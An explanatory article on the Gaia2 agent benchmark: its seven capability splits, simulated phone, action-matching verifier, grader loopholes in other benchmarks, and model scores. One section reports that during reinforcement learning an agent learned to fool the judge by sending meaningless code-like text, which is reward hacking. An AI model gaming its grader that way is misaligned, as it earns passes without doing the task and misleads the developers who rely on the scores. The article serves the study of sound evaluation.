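# Benchmarks that split agent tasks by capability: what scores on noise, ambiguity, timing and collaboration show about AI agents

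## What is a capability split, and what world does the agent act in?

A capability split is a group of tasks within a benchmark that all test one kind of difficulty and are scored separately from the rest. People who test AI agents use splits to find out where an agent fails. For example, it may get lost in a long search or miss a deadline, and a single overall score would hide the difference. The fullest example is Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta released in September 2025. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe its seven splits, all set in a simulated smartphone, in *Gaia2*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

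In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function such as "search emails" or "order a cab". A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called the scaffold (sometimes "harness"), runs the tool calls, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. El Filali and Bedar (2026) stress in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a test measures the scaffold as well as the model, because a restrictive scaffold can keep a good model from performing well. Froger and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for every model, a ReAct loop in which the model writes a thought, makes one tool call, reads the result and repeats.

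Each test item is a scenario with a starting state (what is on the phone), a user request, a schedule of events that happen during the task, and a method for checking success. A program called the verifier compares the changes the agent made with a recorded solution and returns only success or failure.

The usual score for a split is pass@1, the share of scenarios that the agent solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. A Gaia2 split has 160 scenarios, so three runs give 480 attempts, and one extra success adds about 0.2 percentage points. Related metrics give very different numbers for the same agent. In El Filali and Bedar's example, an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 34.3 percent chance of three successes in a row. An agent that always solves the same 70 percent of scenarios and always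 fails the rest also gets the same pass@1 as one that solves each scenario seven times out of ten, though a user would notice the difference.

### From GAIA to Gaia2

Gaia2 is named after GAIA, a benchmark from 2023. Hugging Face's launch post, *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), describes GAIA as three levels of information-retrieval questions that took tools, web browsing and reasoning to answer. GAIA was read-only, so the agent looked things up and gave an answer without changing anything in the world. Within two years the easiest levels had become too easy and the best systems were close to solving the hardest. Gaia2's splits group tasks by what makes them hard, rather than by how hard they are, as GAIA's levels did. As in GAIA, the tasks need no specialist knowledge, and a person should in principle be able to solve all of them.

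Other benchmarks had meanwhile added actions. AppWorld and ToolSandbox gave agents simulated apps whose contents they could change, and tau-bench had them serve a simulated user in settings such as an airline. But in most of these tests, the environment did not change while the agent was thinking. In *ARE*, Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues (2025) criticize tau-bench and SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, for this. In a conference talk, Froger and colleagues extended the criticism to GAIA, AppWorld and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Even in Vending-Bench, where the agent runs a business over many simulated days, the clock moves only when the agent acts, and new events arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

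This history comes from the successor's developers, who had an interest in making the gap look wide. The design choice still matters, because in a world that stays frozen while the agent works, the agent isn't penalized for being slow, and no new information can arrive partway through a task to spoil a plan that was sound when the agent made it.

### The simulated phone

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a general-purpose platform for building simulated worlds. Meta released the two together. Gaia2's world, called Mobile, has twelve apps, including Messages, Chats, Emails, Calendar, Contacts, Shopping, Cabs and Files. The apps give the agent 101 tools in total, and each app keeps its own data. A read action only looks at data, such as searching the inbox, while a write action changes something, such as sending an email. The verifier ignores read actions when scoring, so agents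 may browse as much as they like.

ARE also supplies two basic apps in every environment. The agent and user communicate through one, so even a plain reply to the user counts as a tool call. The other gives the agent the current time and lets it wait for a set period or until something happens.

The phone comes in ten versions, which the developers call universes. All ten have the same apps and rules, but each is built around a different invented person, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete. The developers started with short character sketches from a public collection and had a language model (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct) write the contents. They filled the Contacts app before the apps that depend on it, so that someone who sends an email is also listed as a contact. The Shopping app holds 500 products sampled from a public Amazon dataset.

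The *ARE* paper puts the average universe at about 400,000 tokens of raw text (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), or about 800,000 with the structure of the app data included. Neither figure counts the contents of the file system. The tested models could take in at least 128,000 tokens at a time, so a model near that minimum could not read the whole phone at once and had to search it.

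The developers acknowledge that they did not enforce some kinds of consistency in the fictional lives. A message may have a timestamp when the calendar shows its sender busy elsewhere, and a photo that someone mentions in a chat may not exist in the files. It is hard to know whether these inconsistencies ever mislead an agent, but scenarios that depend on cross-checking two apps are the first place to look.

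### Events, notifications and the clock

Everything that happens in ARE is an event: the user's request, a tool call by the agent, a scheduled email from a friend. The platform logs each event with a timestamp. Scenario writers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for some interval after another event. They arrange the events in a dependency graph, a diagram of arrows in which an event can fire only after every event that points to it has finished. For example, if a friend's reply depends on the agent's invitation, the reply can't arrive before the invitation goes out. The arrows never form a loop, and independent branches can run in parallel. The environment behaves identically each time it runs with the same starting state and random seed, so differences between two such runs come from the agent.

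The agent does not automatically see what happens. It learns of events through notifications, much as a phone's owner does, and the scaffold inserts any waiting notifications into the model's input just before the model's next step. ARE has three settings:

- Low: the agent hears only from the user.
- Medium, the default in Gaia2: the agent also gets notice of new emails and messages, changes to orders, cancelled cab rides, and calendar entries that other people add or delete.
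- High: the agent gets notice of everything, including new products in the shop and new flats on the rental market.

An agent can always check the inbox, regardless of the notification setting. Under the default setting, it sometimes has to check for changes itself. For example, if the user wants a pair of shoes as soon as the shop has them, the agent won't be notified when they become available.

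The main difference from older benchmarks is that simulated time passes while the agent works, including while the model generates text. If a friend's message is due 20 seconds into a scenario and the model spends 40 seconds on its first thought, the message will already be there when the model takes its second step. By any given step, more will therefore have changed in a slow model's world than in a fast model's.

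By default, the simulation pauses while the model generates, then moves its clock forward by the time the generation took. The developers did this so that server outages and rate limits, which are unrelated to the model's speed, would not use up the agent's time. When the agent chooses to wait, the simulation skips from one scheduled event to the next, so hours of simulated time can pass in minutes.

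The agent works in turns. A turn starts when the agent receives a message from the user or notice of an event, and ends when it reports back to the user. The clock stops between turns. A run ends when the agent completes the last turn, when its work fails the check at the end of a turn, or when it hits a limit, such as 200 steps or the length of text the model can take in.

### One scenario from request to end

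The *ARE* paper illustrates all this with a small errand about a password for a streaming service. It goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent to get the family streaming password from the user's mother. This message is the first event, and it sets the agent going.
2. The agent looks through the messages (read actions) and then writes to the mother in the Chats app (a write action). The platform logs both.
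3. The agent tells the user that the request has gone out. That ends the turn. The clock stops and the verifier checks the work so far.
4. The user sends a second instruction: pass the password on to the father as soon as it arrives. The clock starts again, and the agent goes to the Chats app to look for the mother's answer.
5. Meanwhile a scheduled event fires. The mother has answered by email, and a notification of the new email enters the model's input at its next step.
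6. The agent gives up on the chat, opens the email, extracts the password, forwards it to the father and reports to the user. The verifier goes through the complete log and the run ends.

Step 5 is the hard one. The question went out in one app and the answer comes back in another, so an agent that kept checking only the chat would never find it. Here the agent gets a notification, but at the low setting it would have had to check the inbox unprompted. If it had failed the first turn, for example by writing to the wrong person, the run would have ended at step 3 and the agent would not have received the second instruction.

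This errand could be classified as a test of several abilities. The agent has to do some searching and sending, and it has to change course when the email arrives. The words "as soon as" also make it sound like a test of timing. The same classification problem arises with the scenarios in Gaia2.

### The seven splits

Five of the splits, called the core splits, have their own scenarios, written by human annotators. The other two, Noise and Agent2Agent, are augmentations, which take existing scenarios and change the environment around them. The examples below paraphrase those from Froger and colleagues.

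| Split | What it stresses | Example | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Many write actions, often in a set order | Make every contact aged 24 or under one year older | 160 |
| Search | Many read actions across apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live; if there is a tie, take the first in the alphabet | 160 |
| Ambiguity | Noticing that a request is impossible, contradictory or unclear | Book an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. on six successive days, and ask if anything clashes | 160 |
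| Adaptability | Changing the plan when the world responds | Arrange to view a property with a friend; if she suggests another property or time, update the booking | 160 |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | Ask today's colleagues who is ordering the cab; if nobody answers within three minutes, order one | 160 |
| Noise | Coping with failing tools and irrelevant events | The Adaptability task above, with random tool errors and stray messages | 160, reused |
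| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | The Search task above, with agents in place of the Contacts and Chats apps | 160, reused |

The five core splits contain 800 scenarios. The developers picked 160 of these, drawn from all five splits, to form Gaia2-mini, a cheaper version of the whole test. They ran Gaia2-mini once with noise added and once with app-agents (agents that each control one app and carry out requests from the main agent). These two versions add 320 scenarios, so the benchmark has 1,120 scenarios but only 800 different tasks.

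Scenarios can be reused with their recorded solutions because these changes do not affect the correct result. For example, the city where most of the user's friends live is the same whether the agent opens the Chats app itself or has to ask another agent about it. Reuse avoids the considerable labour of creating new scenarios. Because the overall Gaia2 score is the plain average of the seven split scores, reuse also means that two-sevenths of it comes from scenarios already counted once in the core splits.

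The *Scenarios* page in Meta's documentation for the platform swaps the descriptions of Ambiguity and Adaptability. It also puts the number of universes at about 20, while both papers put it at ten.

### "Flavors" rather than dimensions

Froger and colleagues describe the core categories as dominant "flavors" rather than strictly independent dimensions, so the seven columns of scores are not seven separate scales. The categories overlap because any natural task is a mixture. They give the example of a Time task, which often needs searching and execution as well.

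This is in slight tension with the instructions to annotators, who were asked to write scenarios that isolate one capability at a time. The two are compatible if a scenario can require several capabilities while only one of them makes it hard. In the cab example, before the three-minute limit matters, the agent has to find today's meetings in the calendar, work out which of the people are colleagues and write to each of them separately. The annotator intends those steps to be easy. But an agent that overlooks one colleague fails the scenario, which lowers its Time score even if its timing was perfect.

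Froger and colleagues still claim that the splits allow "clear failure-mode attribution", meaning that a developer can tell what went wrong. This seems too strong if the developer has only the scores. A low Time score with high Execution and Search scores does suggest a problem with timing, since the agent can evidently do the groundwork. But if all three scores are low, someone has to read the logs to find the cause.

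They also considered a split for scenarios that deliberately combine capabilities, but decided against it. In early experiments, scenarios that combined three or more distinct capabilities were unnatural and gave no clear evaluation signal. They report this briefly and without figures, but the lack of a clear signal is plausible. When an agent fails a task that is ambiguous, urgent and subject to change all at once, a bare "failure" doesn't show which difficulty caused it.

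The first half is less convincing, because real errands do combine difficulties. A person might naturally ask an assistant to rebook a cancelled trip before the office closes, while leaving out half the details. Such tasks may be hard to write well inside a simulated phone, where each needs a single correct set of write actions. Gaia2 relies on whatever mix of difficulties its ordinary scenarios contain, and it has no score for how an agent copes when several of the named difficulties are severe at once.

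The *ARE* paper calls these capabilities necessary "though not sufficient" for a general-purpose agent, and it names memory, long-horizon decision-making and self-improvement as abilities that Gaia2 does not explicitly test. It sketches a possible memory test on the same phone, in which the agent would read through a universe beforehand and then be forbidden all read actions during the scenario, so that it would have to act on what it remembers.

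## How does the benchmark decide that a run succeeded?

Gaia2's verifier checks each run against a recorded solution, which lists the smallest set of write actions that solves the scenario. A human annotator writes this list of oracle actions in advance, and a run succeeds only if the agent's write actions match it. The list leaves out read actions because many searches can lead to the same correct result.

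### The matching procedure

*ARE* sets out the procedure, which runs in this order:

1. **Count the calls.** The verifier counts how often the agent used each write tool and compares the totals with those of the oracle actions. If the annotator recorded one sent email and the agent sent two, the run fails here.
2. **Sort the oracle actions.** Some actions depend on others, and the verifier puts each one after the actions it depends on.
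3. **Look for a partner.** For each oracle action in turn, the verifier looks for an agent action that used the same tool and that it has not already paired.
4. **Compare the arguments** (the details that the agent filled in when it called the tool). Some must match exactly, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering. Free text goes to a judge, a language model that reads the user's request and both versions of the text and decides whether they are equivalent. The judge has guidelines for each tool. Those for emails, for example, cover the signature.
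5. **Check the order.** If an oracle action depends on another, the agent must have done the other one first. Two actions that depend only on a third can come in either order once the third is done.
6. **Check the timing.** Where the scenario sets a delay, the agent's action must fall within a tolerance window around the right moment.
7. **Require completeness.** The run passes only if every oracle action has found a partner.

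In a scenario with several turns, the verifier goes through these steps at the end of each turn.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Ana the address of a restaurant in the Chats app, then email Tom that Ana has it, and then report back. There are three oracle actions, and each depends on the one before. Two agents attempt the task:

| | Oracle actions | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First write | Chat message to Ana | Chat message to Ana | Email to Tom |
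| Second write | Email to Tom | Email to Tom, worded differently | Chat message to Ana |
| Third write | Report to the user | Report to the user | Report to the user |

Run A passes. The agent used each write tool once, as the annotator did. Ana and Tom are the right recipients, the judge accepts the new wording of the email, and the order is correct.

Run B fails at step 5. The counts agree, and the verifier pairs the first oracle action with the agent's second write. The email to Tom has the right recipient and content, but the agent sent it before the chat message it depends on. Ana and Tom end up with the same information in both runs, so a check of who had received what would have passed Run B too. The runs still differ for the user, because Tom's email in Run B was untrue when it arrived.

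### How often the verifier is right

To test the verifier, Froger and colleagues took 450 runs by agents built on various models and labelled each one by hand as a success or failure. They also tried a simpler alternative, in which a language model receives all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and returns a single verdict. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Method | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
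|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Judge that sees everything at once | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agreement is the share of runs on which the method's verdict matched the human label. Precision is the share of the runs it passed that were real successes, and recall is the share of the real successes that it passed.

Together, these rates imply that roughly 145 of the 450 runs were real successes. On that estimate, Gaia2's verifier wrongly failed about seven runs and wrongly passed one or two, while the all-at-once judge wrongly passed more than a hundred. In their conference talk, Froger and colleagues attribute these wrong passes to the length of the log, which leads a language model to hallucinate and approve too much. Gaia2's verifier gives its judge only one pair of texts at a time and handles counting and ordering with ordinary code.

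Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between models. An agent that solved 40 percent of the scenarios would score about 38 percent. But the verifier's published rates combine different kinds of scenario, and it may be less accurate on some splits than on others. A Search scenario has only one write action, the final answer, so its verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. An Execution scenario has many write actions, and its verdict depends much more on call counts and exact arguments.

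The choice of judge also matters a little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, recall fell to 0.89, probably because the developers had tuned the instructions for Llama. At that recall, the same 40 percent agent would score about 36 percent.

The test also may not show whether the verifier's rules are good. The annotators recorded the verdict that the verifier *ought* to give, so if they followed its rules, the test shows only that the verifier applies them correctly.

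*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It translates four Gaia2 splits into ten languages, and its team includes several of Gaia2's developers. The team compared verdicts on English runs with the majority view of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa was at least 0.93 on runs where the language-model judge contributed to the verdict, but only 0.71 to 0.73 over all runs. By a rough calculation, the rates in the table above correspond to a kappa of about 0.95, though the two sets of runs and labels may differ.

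This suggests that the fixed checks, such as the call count, cause more of the disagreement than the judge does. Some of the disagreement may also come from the annotators, who agreed only moderately with one another. The judge looks fairly dependable in English. Gaia2's current software uses a newer judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and Caciolai and colleagues found that it agreed with the original on almost every run.

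### What strict matching costs

The procedure assumes that each scenario has only one correct set of write actions. The phone has two chat apps, Messages and Chats. If the annotator used Chats, an agent that sends the same words to the same person through Messages fails. To address this, the developers have annotators write requests that leave little room for choice, though they acknowledge that it is hard to make requests this precise and still have them sound like a real user's.

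An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it also fails. For example, an agent might book a meeting on the wrong day, delete the entry and rebook the meeting on the right day. The calendar ends up correct, but the agent has made two bookings and a deletion where the annotator recorded one booking.

Caciolai and colleagues had three linguists look through runs by Claude Opus 4.7, and they found several correct results that had failed the count check. In one Execution scenario, the agent saved all 13 flats it was supposed to save, but the run failed because it called the tool 14 times. In an Ambiguity scenario, the agent noticed the problem and correctly asked the user about it, but several runs failed because it made six save calls where the annotator had recorded one. Those failures lowered its Ambiguity score even though it had handled the ambiguity well.

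The linguists also found errors by the judge. It rejected one message for misspelling a name, though the agent had not misspelled it. In another scenario, it rejected two answers for leaving out the currency but accepted a third that also left it out.

It's hard to say how many failures are unfair in this way. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 10 percent of Claude's drop in performance outside English to verifier errors. That figure is a share of the drop, not of all failures, and it excludes the harmless repeats, which they classified as agent errors while conceding that these were largely a product of the grading. Outside English, Claude's failures rose most on the count check, by 10.6 percentage points. An unknown share of those added failures had a correct result, so a pass in Gaia2 is stronger evidence than a failure.

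### Grading actions or grading the end state

Froger and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they want to know what the agent did along the way. For safety reasons, they want to distinguish an agent that gets a booking right the first time from one that makes a mistake and then fixes it, which they call "destroy and repair". Many actions on a phone, such as emailing the wrong person, can't be undone. They also say that people find a list of actions easier to write and check than a comparison of two database states.

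Tau-bench instead compares the database at the end of the run with the correct final state, so an agent may get there by any route. But an agent that does nothing can pass when the correct final state is the same as the starting state. This happens in some of tau-bench's airline tasks, which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent is supposed to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. The empty responses would fail in Gaia2, where every turn has to end with a message to the user.

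Tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, checks some expected actions as well as the final state, but its graders can still pass wrong solutions. *Veritas* (2026) reports weak grading in 57 of tau2-bench's 146 tasks, each confirmed by running a wrong solution through the real grader. In 24 of these tasks, the database comparison passed a run that did nothing. In the other 33, the grader rejected such a run but accepted one that was nearly correct.

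A check of the end state can also miss damage outside the part of the database it inspects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs and added one unrequested change to each. One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to colleagues who still owe money for a dinner. The correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice. AppWorld's tests still passed the run because they matched each new request to a colleague who owed money but never counted the requests.

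Abrich tested 16 task templates. In five of them, repeating the last write changed the data, and the tests caught the repeat in three and missed it in two. WorkArena tests agents on office software in a browser. When its grader checked only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field. Abrich chose the repeated writes and extra fields after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents trigger them. But agents do make this kind of mistake. In AppWorld's own baseline tests, 29 failed runs had sent the same payment request twice.

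Gaia2's count check would catch a duplicate payment request, but it would be stricter than necessary because it counts calls. Abrich's repair for AppWorld counts new payment requests instead, and it rejected every duplicate while still passing the correct runs. An agent that saves 13 flats with 14 calls would pass a check of this kind. Counting records would not catch an agent that destroys something and then restores it, so a verifier meant to catch this still has to check the actions.

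Froger and colleagues describe ToolSandbox as using milestones, which a run has to reach, and minefields, which it has to avoid. A task designer can therefore require an intermediate step or forbid a dangerous one without prescribing the rest of the run. Gaia2 in effect makes every oracle action a milestone and every other write action a minefield. Annotators then don't have to imagine all the ways a run could go wrong, but the rule also forbids actions that no user would mind.

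### An agent that learned to fool the judge

Froger and colleagues also used the verifier for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward whenever the verifier passes its run and learns to do more of what earned it. During this training, an agent learned to exploit an early version of the judge on Search scenarios. Instead of an answer, it sent the user increasingly complicated text that looked like code and contained no useful information, and the judge accepted it. The developers stopped this by adding a check, the same for every task, on the general style of the agent's messages.

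It makes sense that this happened on Search, where a task has only one write action and an agent can pass by fooling the judge once. On an Execution task, the agent would also need to make the right number of calls and give the right values for arguments that require an exact match, both of which are checked by code rather than a language model.

The episode shows that the verifier's precision of 0.99 may not hold when a developer trains an agent on Gaia2. That precision was measured on a fixed set of 450 runs. Training reinforces any behavior that the verifier wrongly accepts, so even a rare error can become common. The style check worked against the one exploit the developers saw, but others might appear in a longer training run.

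### Audits of faulty tasks and graders

Other agent benchmarks have worse problems. Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark lacks *task validity* if an agent can solve a task without the ability it targets, or can't solve it despite having that ability. A benchmark lacks *outcome validity* if its grading doesn't match whether the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any of the jobs. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, weak tests inflated the measured success rate by 31 percentage points.

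Their checklist sets three requirements for a grader that compares states. The grader should accept every outcome that a successful agent could reach, check that the agent left unrelated things alone, and use a correct state complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change. Gaia2's verifier grades actions instead of states, but the same requirements make sense for it. It catches unrelated changes well, since any extra write causes a failure, and a trivial change is unlikely to pass because the verifier also compares the arguments of each action. But it doesn't accept every good outcome, because a run fails if the agent satisfied the user with a different set of actions.

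By 2026, researchers had begun to use AI for these audits. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major defects, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7 percent of all tasks and 20.6 percent of those that test agents and tool use.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. When the team checked by hand a few findings that an earlier Claude model, acting as the auditor, had made on Terminal-Bench 2, about a quarter were at least partly wrong. The auditor also found only 14 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had independently fixed. Even so, the defects are common enough to change results. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with issues, average performance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.6 percent and the ranking of models changed.

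To catch faulty scenarios, Gaia2's developers had several independent annotators review each one and used editing software that flagged logical errors such as contradictory timings. The only outside check, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers just a handful of the scenarios. The researchers converted more than 80 benchmarks to run on a common platform, Harbor, then looked for tasks that were hard for good reasons. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. That proportion can't be generalized to whole benchmarks, because tasks that nobody can solve are bound to be among the hardest.

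Four Gaia2 scenarios reached the human reviewers, and all four had been broken by the conversion to Harbor. Harbor's version never triggered the scheduled events that the verifier was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. We can learn almost nothing about the quality of the originals from four scenarios out of 800. But these failures show how easily a benchmark that depends on events can break when someone moves it to other software, and that a broken scenario looks the same in the scores as a very hard task.

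## Which models score well on which splits?

In September 2025, the best agent on Gaia2 averaged 42.1 percent over the seven splits and the weakest averaged 4.4 percent. The table below shows eight of the sixteen entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, all of which Meta submitted that month. The labels "high" and "Thinking" mean that the model reasoned at length before acting. These models are now old, but no later set of scores covering all seven splits has turned up.

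| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
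| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus (open) | 43.1 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

"Open" marks open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The others are proprietary, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service.

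Froger and colleagues give the same scores in their paper but leave out DeepSeek's models. In the abstract, they call Kimi K2 the best open-weight model with 21 percent, although their table lists 20.1. Two versions of DeepSeek V3.1 score higher on the leaderboard, with 21.9 and 23.1. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025) reported DeepSeek's lead in October, months before the paper appeared at ICLR.

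### Why Execution and Search come out highest

Execution and Search are the two highest scores in fifteen of the sixteen entries. Grok-4 is the exception.

This is partly because of how the developers built Gaia2. According to Froger and colleagues, scenarios in the other core splits need a balanced mix of reads and writes, and each has an extra challenge, such as a deadline or an unexpected reply. Noise and Agent2Agent add difficulties too, so Execution and Search come closest to testing plain tool use.

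The developers also ran a baseline agent on the finished scenarios to calibrate their difficulty. The scores therefore depend partly on the developers' choices, and 69 percent on Execution doesn't mean that an agent would complete 69 percent of ordinary errands on a real phone. An average human annotator can solve every task, though more slowly than any of the models.

An agent can fail a long task even when every step is easy. In the Execution example, the agent must make every contact aged 24 or under one year older. If ten contacts qualify, and the agent gets each edit right 95 percent of the time with independent errors, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99 percent per edit, this rises to 90 percent. Real errors often come in groups, since an agent that misreads "24 or under" will get several contacts wrong at once.

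In Search scenarios, the agent's only write action is its answer to the user. Under the annotator guidelines, answers should be short, easy to check and free of complex computation. In one scenario, the agent has to find the city where most of the user's friends live, where a friend is any contact with whom the user has at least one one-to-one conversation in Chats. The agent has to go through the conversations, leave out the group chats, look up each friend's city in Contacts and count how many live in each.

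Search can tolerate more error than Execution. An agent that overlooks one friend out of thirty will usually still name the right most common city and pass, while an agent that overlooks one contact in the Execution example fails. This doesn't apply to every Search question (an exact count would be just as strict), but it may help explain why Search scores are higher than Execution scores in eleven of the sixteen entries.

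Model size also seems to affect scores on the two splits differently. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight family, and pooled the scores over eleven languages. One model uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

| Qwen 3.5 model | Parameters in use per token | Execution | Search |
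|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 10.1 | 22.0 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 21.4 | 30.6 |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 20.7 | 34.3 |

The 122-billion-parameter model matched the 27-billion-parameter one on Search but scored less than half as much on Execution. This may be because long series of writes depend mainly on the number of active parameters, while searching also benefits from the total number. Four models from one family are too few to confirm this explanation.

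In their conference talk, Froger and colleagues reported that strong models read much more before their first write, while weaker ones tend to give up after a few failed calls. Overall scores rose with the average number of tool calls per scenario. The researchers conclude that exploration drives success. That is plausible, but success may also partly explain the higher number of calls, because a failed turn ends the run and an agent that fails early has fewer chances to make them.

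The choice of apps explains little of the difference in the models' scores. Froger and colleagues found that all the models used the twelve apps in nearly the same proportions.

### The odd case of Grok-4

Grok-4 scored 57.5 on Search, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8.8 on Execution, where Gemini scored 39.2 and even Llama 4 Maverick scored 13.8. The leaderboard lists three runs, but the margins of error published with Grok-4's scores are consistent with a single run of 160 scenarios. Even with one run, the gap of almost 49 points between Grok-4's Search and Execution scores is far too large to be chance.

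Grok-4 could evidently find information on the phone and report it, but it seems to have struggled when a task required several changes. Its Noise and Agent2Agent scores fit this explanation. Grok-4 scored higher on those splits (15.6 and 14.4) than on Execution, while every other model in the table scored lower on them. Both splits reuse some Search scenarios, and Grok-4 may have passed mostly those.

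It is less clear whether the model was bad at long series of writes or something went wrong between the model and the scaffold. Faults of the second kind do happen. Caciolai and colleagues traced Kimi 2.6's near-zero score in one scaffold to the scaffold dropping the model's reasoning and tool calls. *Nex-N1* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models trained for agent tasks, says that MiniMax-M2 scored 0 on a coding benchmark in one scaffold, because it kept opening the wrong folder, and 64.5 on the same tasks in another.

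A fault that struck at random steps would probably have lowered Grok-4's Search score too, since searching also takes many steps. A fault that explains these scores would have to affect writes in particular. Meta publishes the logs behind the leaderboard, so someone could check whether Grok-4 made wrong changes or stopped before making any. Without that check, its 8.8 is weak evidence about what the model can do, and its mean of 15.7 is of little use as a summary of such uneven scores.

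### Did any model dominate?

No model dominates across capabilities in the 2025 scores, as the paper's abstract states. GPT-5 (high) scored highest on Execution, Search, Ambiguity and Noise, and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored highest on Adaptability, Time and Agent2Agent. GPT-5 (high) scored zero on Time, and six entries beat it on Agent2Agent.

Claude leads on Adaptability by only 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The paper's table prints GPT-5's 40.4 in bold as the best score. The bolding is probably left over from an earlier version, since GPT-5 led until Meta submitted the Thinking variant of Claude almost three weeks after the first batch.

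The main trade-off was between GPT-5 and Claude, so "no model dominates" overstates the variety in the results. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking beat every model outside the GPT-5 family on all seven splits. Claude 4 Sonnet without the extra reasoning still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all seven.

Lower in the ranking, models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual splits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus are less than three points apart overall, but Gemini scored 23 points higher on Search, while DeepSeek scored 15 points higher on Adaptability and slightly higher on Execution. Gemini was the better choice of the two for looking things up, but DeepSeek might have been better for arranging meetings with people who change their minds.

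### Newer scores

In October 2025, Hugging Face announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM, an open-weight model family, were waiting for evaluation. A copy of the leaderboard stored in June 2026 included neither. It still had only the sixteen entries from September 2025, all submitted by Meta.

Cai and colleagues reported 43.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, using the official settings. That is higher than GPT-5's 42 percent, which Froger and colleagues still gave as the best result in their April 2026 talk. Cai and colleagues also reported 24.9 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, 18.3 for MiniMax-M2 and 17.1 for GLM-4.6. They gave only overall scores, which don't show on which splits Sonnet 4.5 gained on its predecessor or GLM-4.6 fell behind.

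The best source of newer split scores is the English baseline in Caciolai and colleagues' August 2026 translation study, which covers four splits. They left Time, Noise and Agent2Agent for later because frontier agents are furthest from saturating those. The table gives pass@1 for six of their seven models.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 63.9 |
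| GPT-5.4 | 63.0 | 82.1 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 67.6 | 26.4 | 31.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 (open) | 51.7 | 81.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 50.3 | 70.9 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (open) | 54.8 | 58.4 | 20.0 | 39.6 |

These figures differ from the study's main results, which use pass@3, the share of scenarios that the agent solves at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 82.7 on pass@3 but about 71 on pass@1. The 82.7 can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 42.1, which is a pass@1 score and also includes the three hardest splits.

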